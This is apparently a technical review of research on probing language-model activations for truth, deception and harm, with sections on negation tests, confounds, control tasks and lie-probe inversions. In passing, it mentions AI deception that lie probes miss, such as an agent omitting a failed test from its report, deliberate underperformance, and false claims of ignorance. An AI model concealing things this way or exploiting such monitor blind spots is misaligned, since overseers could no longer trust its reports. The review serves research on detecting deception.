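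They could also predict how well a probe would transfer. For two probes with directions w_A and w_B, and test activations with covariance Σ, they calculated

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

When the second probe was trained on the test domain, the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine between the probes' directions accounted for 56%. A strongly negative correlation predicts an inversion, but calculating it requires labels from the new domain.

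### False statements without deception

Sarcasm, acting and translation can also produce false statements that aren't lies. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind research on AI deception, applies existing deception probes to sarcastic replies, games in which the user asks for wrong answers only, and prompts to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these harmless texts as deceptive. Every text in these tests has the label "honest", so the results don't show whether the probes would still score real lies higher than these texts.

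Another design keeps the statement constant and changes the prompt before it. The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) learned to distinguish whether a factual statement followed a prompt to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. The label can always be identified from the wording of the prompt, though not from the statement itself. In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions didn't consistently rank the model's actual lies.

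von Klinski and colleagues removed this confound by putting a truthful and a false answer after the same prompt, such as one telling the model that it is a staunch flat-earther. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed in this condition.

### Inversions on new datasets

EleutherAI tested lie probes more broadly after entering a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Its researchers had trained more than ten linear probes, mostly from differences of means, and later ran the ones they still had on a collection of deception datasets. The full collection has 28 datasets, which cover secret keeping, deliberate underperformance, false claims of ignorance and other behaviours. All five linear probes tested had a statistically significant inversion on at least one new dataset, although each did very well on some others.

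If a probe performed at chance on 28 independent datasets, and each test used the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one apparent inversion would be about 50%. The probability that all five probes would show one by luck is much lower. Another example comes from the competition's own baselines, where one probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on a dataset of Qwen 3.5 responses and 0.34 on the corresponding Gemma 3 dataset. With 400 examples, about half of them lies, 0.34 would be more than five standard errors below chance.

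EleutherAI interprets the probes as detecting real signals whose relation to lying changes with the situation. This resembles the inversion on negated statements, but a new dataset changes the topic, the style and the reason for lying all at once, so researchers can't tell from the scores which feature reversed, whereas they could with a controlled transformation.

Some deception involves no false sentence to transform. A lie detector scores only assertions, as Anthropic notes on its alignment blog, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. An agent's report that leaves out a failed test may contain only true sentences, and negating them wouldn't show whether a probe detects the omission.

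### Harmful claims and their negations

Few studies have tested harm probes with negation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, did so with PA-CCS, which applies CCS to pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained linear CCS probes on the resulting texts at every layer of 16 models.

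Call the probe's outputs s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. PA-CCS uses two measures of consistency, alongside accuracy:

Polar Consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Polar Consistency should be close to zero, because a probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one. A negative value means the probe scores the safe statement higher with one ending and the harmful statement higher with the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Neither measure is enough by itself, as four cases show.

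| What the probe does | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts safe claims, rejects harmful ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts harmful claims, rejects safe ones | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 0.5 every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detects only "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Polar Consistency is zero in all four cases. Sadiekh and colleagues report that probes with at least 75% accuracy in the larger models had a median Polar Consistency of 0.055 and a median Contradiction Index of 0.410. A probe with no information would have a Contradiction Index of 0.5, which is not much higher. A probe that gave 0.71 to the claims it accepted and 0.29 to the others would have an index of about 0.41. In the extended version of the paper, Sadiekh and colleagues warn that relying on a single measure can lead to wrong conclusions.

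To vary negation, they built a second dataset of 625 pairs that use "not". The word appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so its presence alone does little to predict the label. They then replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Between the "not" dataset and one with more varied wording, these scores differed by only 0.030 and 0.073. Other replacements, such as "moo" and "432", also lowered a probe's accuracy when it had separated the original statements reasonably well.

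A probe that used only the other words would not have been affected, so the probes must have responded to "not" in some way. But a nonsense word might also disturb a probe just by making the sentence strange. The replacement also leaves the correct label unclear. "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" keeps the label "harmful" from the original sentence with "not", though it now looks more like a compliment. Deleting "not" would give a clearer test, because the sentence would then be safe and the probe's score should reverse.

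Many of the pairs are also not strict negations. For example, the harmful statement "Men should not show vulnerability" has the safe counterpart "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", which adds a claim about respect. People would call most of the safe statements true, so a truth probe could pass the test without detecting harm. Harmless falsehoods, such as "Paris is in Japan", and accurate but dangerous instructions would distinguish a harm probe from a truth probe.

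### Replacing the harmful part of a request

For requests, changing the harmful content gives a clearer expected label than adding "not". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious requests from ordinary instructions, then used GPT-4o to turn requests such as "How to make a bomb" into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as "How to make a bread". The table shows the probes' accuracy on requests based on AdvBench, a collection of malicious prompts. The paraphrased requests are the harmless ones in a different form.

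| Model | Original, malicious | Harmless, same form | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes called most harmless requests malicious until the form changed, so they relied heavily on form. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". However, a bias towards "malicious" could produce the 20.6% accuracy without the probes having inverted the two classes. Calculating an AUROC on the harmless requests mixed with malicious ones of the same form would show whether the probes could still tell them apart.

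### Is "not good" the opposite of "good"?

Sentiment is a matter of degree, and "not" can weaken a word without reversing it. *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) makes a similar point about models that represent word meanings as vectors. In logic, "not red" covers everything that isn't red, but in such a model its vector should stay close to those of other colours. Negation therefore shouldn't be expected to exactly reverse a sentiment probe's score for many phrases, and human ratings are a better guide to the expected result. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, has ratings for every phrase as well as whole sentences, so a researcher can look up how readers rated a negated phrase before testing the probe.

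The most direct test covered only 27 negated words in an old model, GPT2-small. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used positive and negative adjectives to find a sentiment direction, then measured the negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", along that direction at layers 1 and 10. "Fail" and "doubt" were negative at first and became positive in later layers, after the model had combined them with the earlier "never" or "don't".

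They estimated the direction in five ways. All 27 words changed sign with logistic regression, 24 with the difference of means, and 21 with principal component analysis. The typical size of the change ranged from 44% to 107%, depending on the method. "Not" couldn't make "doubt" positive and "like" negative if it only shifted every word by the same amount. Measuring the same words in sentences without negation would help confirm that the change came from "not" rather than from a general drift between layers.

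Later studies have mostly examined other questions about sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a shared sentiment direction plus further structure that depends on how a text uses sentiment, which suggests that a single direction may miss part of the concept. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), probes on the full activations of a half-billion-parameter model correctly classified about 89% of film-review phrases and 92% of tweets. These figures don't measure accuracy on negated phrases separately, so they don't show how a probe would score "not good".

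If a probe did fail on such phrases, the error might come from the model. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was about 40%. Finding an alternative answer is a different task from recognising faint praise, so a sentiment test should also ask the model itself to rate the negated phrases.

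## Which confounds survive when a probe passes?

A confound survives a negation test if it reverses whenever truth does. Common belief usually reverses this way. Most people believe that Paris is in France and reject the claim that it isn't, so a probe that tracks common belief classifies both statements correctly. Alice's opinion also survives, provided that she has one and doesn't contradict herself. Word association doesn't survive, because adding "not" leaves the association between "Paris" and "France" unchanged.

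Adding conjunctions and disjunctions to the tests rules out properties that don't follow the rules of logic, but a probe can still pass by tracking a property other than truth that follows those rules.

### Why every consistent set of answers passes

Take some simple statements that contain no logical words, and give each a 1 or a 0 in any way at all. Call this assignment v, and extend it to longer statements with the usual rules:

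v(not A) = 1 − v(A)

v(A and B) = the smaller of v(A) and v(B)

v(A or B) = the larger of v(A) and v(B)

The rules give every longer statement exactly one value and ensure that v passes any check that compares a probe's answers with each other. A statement and its negation add up to 1, a conjunction gets a 1 only when both parts do, and a disjunction gets a 0 only when both parts do. These relations hold no matter which simple statements received the 1s, so all 2³ = 8 assignments to three simple statements pass. The table shows two of them.

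| Statement | Truth | Common belief |
|---|---|---|
| A: Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| B: Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 |
| C: Goldfish forget everything within seconds | 0 | 1 |
| not C | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 |
| B or C | 0 | 1 |
| A and not C | 1 | 0 |

Both columns obey the rules in every row, so checking consistency can't show which one gives the actual truth values. Labels can settle this only if they cover C. Suppose the test contains A, B and every statement that can be built from them with "not", "and" and "or". The labels rule out six of the eight assignments. The remaining two agree on A and B, so they also agree on every longer statement, whose value depends only on A and B. Adding the statement C to the test would separate them, but adding more combinations of A and B would not.

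Majority opinion doesn't always follow the logical rule for conjunction. Suppose one person believes both D and E, a second believes only D, and a third believes only E. A majority believes D and a majority believes E, but only one person in three believes "D and E". A probe that tracked majority opinion would label D and E true separately but label their conjunction false, so it would fail the test. Conjunctions can therefore reveal, in principle, that a probe tracks common belief, but not on facts such as the location of Paris, where nearly everyone agrees.

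### The same argument in probabilities

Levinstein and Herrmann make this argument about CCS, which requires a probe's outputs for a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Let x be a statement and P(x) any property of it, such as being commonly believed. For every probability function Pr,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x or not P(x)) = 1

because the second event is the exact opposite of the first. A probe that outputs the first probability for an affirmative statement and the second for its negation therefore meets the requirement. Levinstein and Herrmann add that checking all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but wouldn't come close to isolating truth.

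The second term is not the probability that "not x" is true and commonly believed. A probe that applied "true and commonly believed" to both members of the goldfish pair would reject the claim because it is false and the negation because few people believe it, so its outputs would add up to 0. To pass, such a probe must either treat affirmative and negated statements differently or be tested on a dataset in which every true statement is commonly believed. Datasets of uncontroversial facts come close to meeting that second condition.

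Other properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list survive for similar reasons.

| What the probe might track | When it passes a negation test | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| True and in the style of Wikipedia | Every statement has that style | A truth written in slang |
| True and socially acceptable to assert | No truth in the test is awkward to state | An accurate but rude remark |
| True or asserted in textbooks | The textbooks are right about these facts | A textbook error |
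| True or ambiguous | No statement is ambiguous | "France is hexagonal" |
| Believed by person X | X is right about these facts | One of X's mistakes |

Researchers can add some of the statements that would expose a confound, but others are hard to label as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase." People want a truth probe for questions they can't settle, and those are the questions on which truth is most likely to differ from the other properties a probe might track.

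Farquhar and colleagues proved that CCS training leaves the same freedom. Take any probe, choose any set of questions, and replace both outputs for each question with 1 minus the output. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair adds up to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so each misses 1 by the same amount, yet the probe's answer has reversed. (The proof uses a version of the confidence loss that treats high and low outputs alike.)

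Whether a probe follows such a rival in practice depends on what the activations contain.

### Does a truth probe follow a character's beliefs?

Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe can track a character's opinion on one topic alone. They asked Chinchilla to classify texts by subject, and every prompt included the same description of the general outlook of a character named Alice. Her outlook affected her opinion only on texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion on those texts, but the probes did relatively well on the other subjects, so a test without companies would not have revealed the problem.

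Probes trained with labels seem to resist this better. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Because all 240 are false, a difference between the two groups reflects the character's beliefs rather than truth.

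They trained logistic regression probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, then rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Shift in score towards "true" | Defends the false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
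| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches the model a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. The last row uses different claims from the others. Its score shift is measured on statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, and its percentages on a wider set.

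The model trained on 300 answers identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but the truth probe's scores barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the claims a character would believe from those the character would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The activations therefore contained information about the characters' opinions, but it had little effect on the truth probe's scores.

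This is good evidence that the probe does not track "true according to the character". It is much weaker evidence that the probe does not track common belief. Hardly anyone today believes in the aether, so truth and modern opinion agree on nearly all these statements.

Plausibility is another possible confound. After training on the 300 answers, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, while truths the characters accepted scored 0.86. Most of that 0.43 was present before training. False claims the characters would have rejected had similar scores, so past belief can't explain why both groups scored well above ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

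### Statements that are neither true nor false

The assignments above give every statement a 1 or a 0. A probe that passes every negation test must therefore classify either "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" or its negation as true, although both places are invented.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how probes handle such cases in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their data cover cities, medicines and word definitions. The city set has 5,500 true or false statements and 1,752 about invented places, and both kinds include affirmative and negated versions.

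They also let the true-or-false probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a score into a set of plausible labels. If the set didn't contain exactly one of "true" and "false", they counted the answer as "neither". The probes still often classified invented statements confidently as true or false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, which has a separate class for "neither", did better. Its directions for truth and falsehood weren't exact opposites. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions they span, was 1.93, whereas exact opposites would give 1.

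These results add another surviving confound, "not known to be false". It agrees with "true" on every statement whose truth value the model knows, and on that statement's negation, but the two differ on statements about Staakess. A test that contains only known facts therefore can't separate them.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how much the labelling of invented and fictional statements affects a probe's classification of real facts. In 21 models, they trained a probe with only real truths labelled "true", then retrained it with some of the invented or fictional statements labelled "true" as well. The median share of real truths that the probe classified as true before retraining but not after was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions.

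How a probe classifies real true statements therefore doesn't show how it classifies statements about invented places. This count doesn't measure whether the second probes also learned their new labels. If they did, then "true" and "true or about an invented place" can both be read from the same activations.

The models' answers were far less stable than the probes. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the extra statements in the prompt and asked the models about real ones. When the extra statements were about invented cities, the models stopped accepting a median of 51% to 53% of the real true statements as true, compared with 27% when they were about fictional places such as Bikini Bottom. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. But the small changes in the probes don't show that the models' internal states would stay stable with such a prompt, because the probe experiment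 changed only the labels, not the activations.

### The same fact in other words

A probe may also depend on how a statement is phrased. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues altered statements from four datasets with typos, stray punctuation, negation, the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translation into French and Spanish. They trained more than 2,000 probes across ten models and tested each probe on statements altered in the same way as its training statements.

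They compared each probe's AUROC with the perplexity of the altered text, which is e raised to the average of −log(probability) over its tokens. High perplexity means the model assigns low probability to the text's tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity closely matched how rare the text's word sequences were in those data.

On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarised this decline as a slope (0 means no decline), which was −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.64 when they asked the model directly. With a neural network probe, the slope ranged from −0.07 in Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

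Translation markedly lowered the probe's AUROC without raising perplexity, while negation changed neither. A probe can therefore pass on negated statements and fail on the same facts in French, which suggests that it may track whether a statement is true and phrased in a familiar way, rather than truth alone.

Some of the decline may have other causes. A typing error can make a city's name unrecognisable to the model, and machine translation can change a statement's meaning. Because the probes were trained on the altered text, their failures suggest a problem in the activations as well as a confound in the original probe.

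### Controls that logic can't replace

Each control below rules out either a confound that could remain even when the answers are consistent, or something the probe could do without relying on the model.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What can still survive |
|---|---|---|
| False but common beliefs | Common belief | Expert opinion |
| A probe trained on likely and unlikely text | Text probability as the whole explanation | Other features that go with truth |
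| A model with random weights | A probe that works from the words alone | Any feature the model learned |
| Random labels | Memorisation | Any feature that carries over to new facts |
| Shifting the activations | A feature that the model ignores | A feature that the model uses but that isn't truth |

The goldfish statement is a common misconception. If a probe classifies it as true, the probe may be tracking common belief, or it may be correctly detecting that the model itself treats the statement as true. Choosing misconceptions that the model rejects when asked makes the second explanation less likely. Arithmetic also helps, because people have no opinion about 4,817 × 362 before working it out, and a computer can label the answer.

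Expert opinion is harder to exclude as a confound because the labels come from it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise the related problem that labels reflect human knowledge, which may differ from the model's. A map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but nobody knows in advance whether a given model has learned this.

The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text fail where truth and probability are opposed, so a probe that succeeds there must use something other than probability.

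Bao and colleagues' probes scored near chance on a model with random weights, which shows that the probes relied on something the trained model had learned. But models also learn word associations, so a probe that tracked those would score near chance on the random-weight model too.

### What random labels measure

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control for the possibility that a probe learns the task itself. Their probes read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

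| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network and the linear probe had almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the network could have got much of its accuracy by memorising. Shrinking the network to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on that task.

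To apply the idea to negation, a researcher could give each fact a random label and its negation the opposite label, making the labels arbitrary but consistent, like those in the derivation. How well a probe fits these labels shows how much of its success on facts it was trained on could be memorisation. It would do no better than chance on new facts, because their labels are random too.

A probe that tracks association can be highly selective, because it doesn't need to memorise facts one by one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

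Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt to make the model itself do the classifying. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other tests suggested that it learned little itself. The activations may have made each word easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

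A control can also target one suspected confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for a truth probe could shuffle the labels among statements with similar text probability.

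### When does a pattern represent truth?

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and Levinstein and Herrmann apply them to truth.

| Condition | What it requires for truth | What a logical test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The pattern carries information about truth | Evidence that the information isn't only about a confound that fails to reverse |
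| Use | The model uses the pattern to do its task | Nothing direct |
| Misrepresentation | The pattern can mark a false statement as true | Nothing direct |

A probe can extract correct answers that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle who is always wrong about whether a stock will rise or fall. His nephew reverses his advice and forecasts prices well. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle said, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys according to his own predictions.

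Passing an ordinary accuracy test is little evidence even of what information the activations carry. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that success shows the activations carry correlational information about the target, which is also true when the probe reads a confound. Logical transformations strengthen the evidence by breaking some of those correlations.

Testing whether a model uses the direction a probe finds requires changing the model's activations. To check whether the effect of such a change was specific to truth, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before a statement's final words, then compared the change in the log probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. The difference, in standard deviations of the unexplained variation, was 0.439 for their three-class probe, 0.411 for TTPD and 0.155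 for the mass-mean probe. A shift that made all endings more likely by the same amount would have scored zero. Even a specific effect doesn't rule out other explanations, since shifting activations along a direction for text probability can also change a model's answers.

Misrepresentation is difficult to test because a false statement with a high score looks just like a probe error, but the model's behaviour can help to tell the two apart. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged the characters' false beliefs, the model defended about 7% of those with scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it suggests that some high scores for falsehoods reflect the model's own state, not just noise in the probe.

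### When the probe fails

A probe can fail a test because its training data favored another feature, as in Vicidomini's experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, or because it reads the wrong layer or token. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the model has no representation of truth.

Haller and colleagues attributed Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the earlier probes rather than to the activations, because their own retrained probes handled negation well. That interpretation is reasonable, but the retrained probes may have relied on word association.

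Their conclusion about rewording needs the same caution. They took the failure of retrained probes as evidence that the models' knowledge itself is fragile. But in the Llama 3.1 family, the neural-network probe declined much more sharply at 70 billion parameters, while asking the model directly became slightly more robust with size. The largest model may therefore have kept information that the probe missed, perhaps because its longer activation vectors make overfitting easier.

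*Representation in large language models* treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. That standard is hard to meet with one kind of probe at a few layers. The evidence for absence is stronger when probes trained on balanced data fail at every layer and the model also does no better than chance when asked about the same statements.
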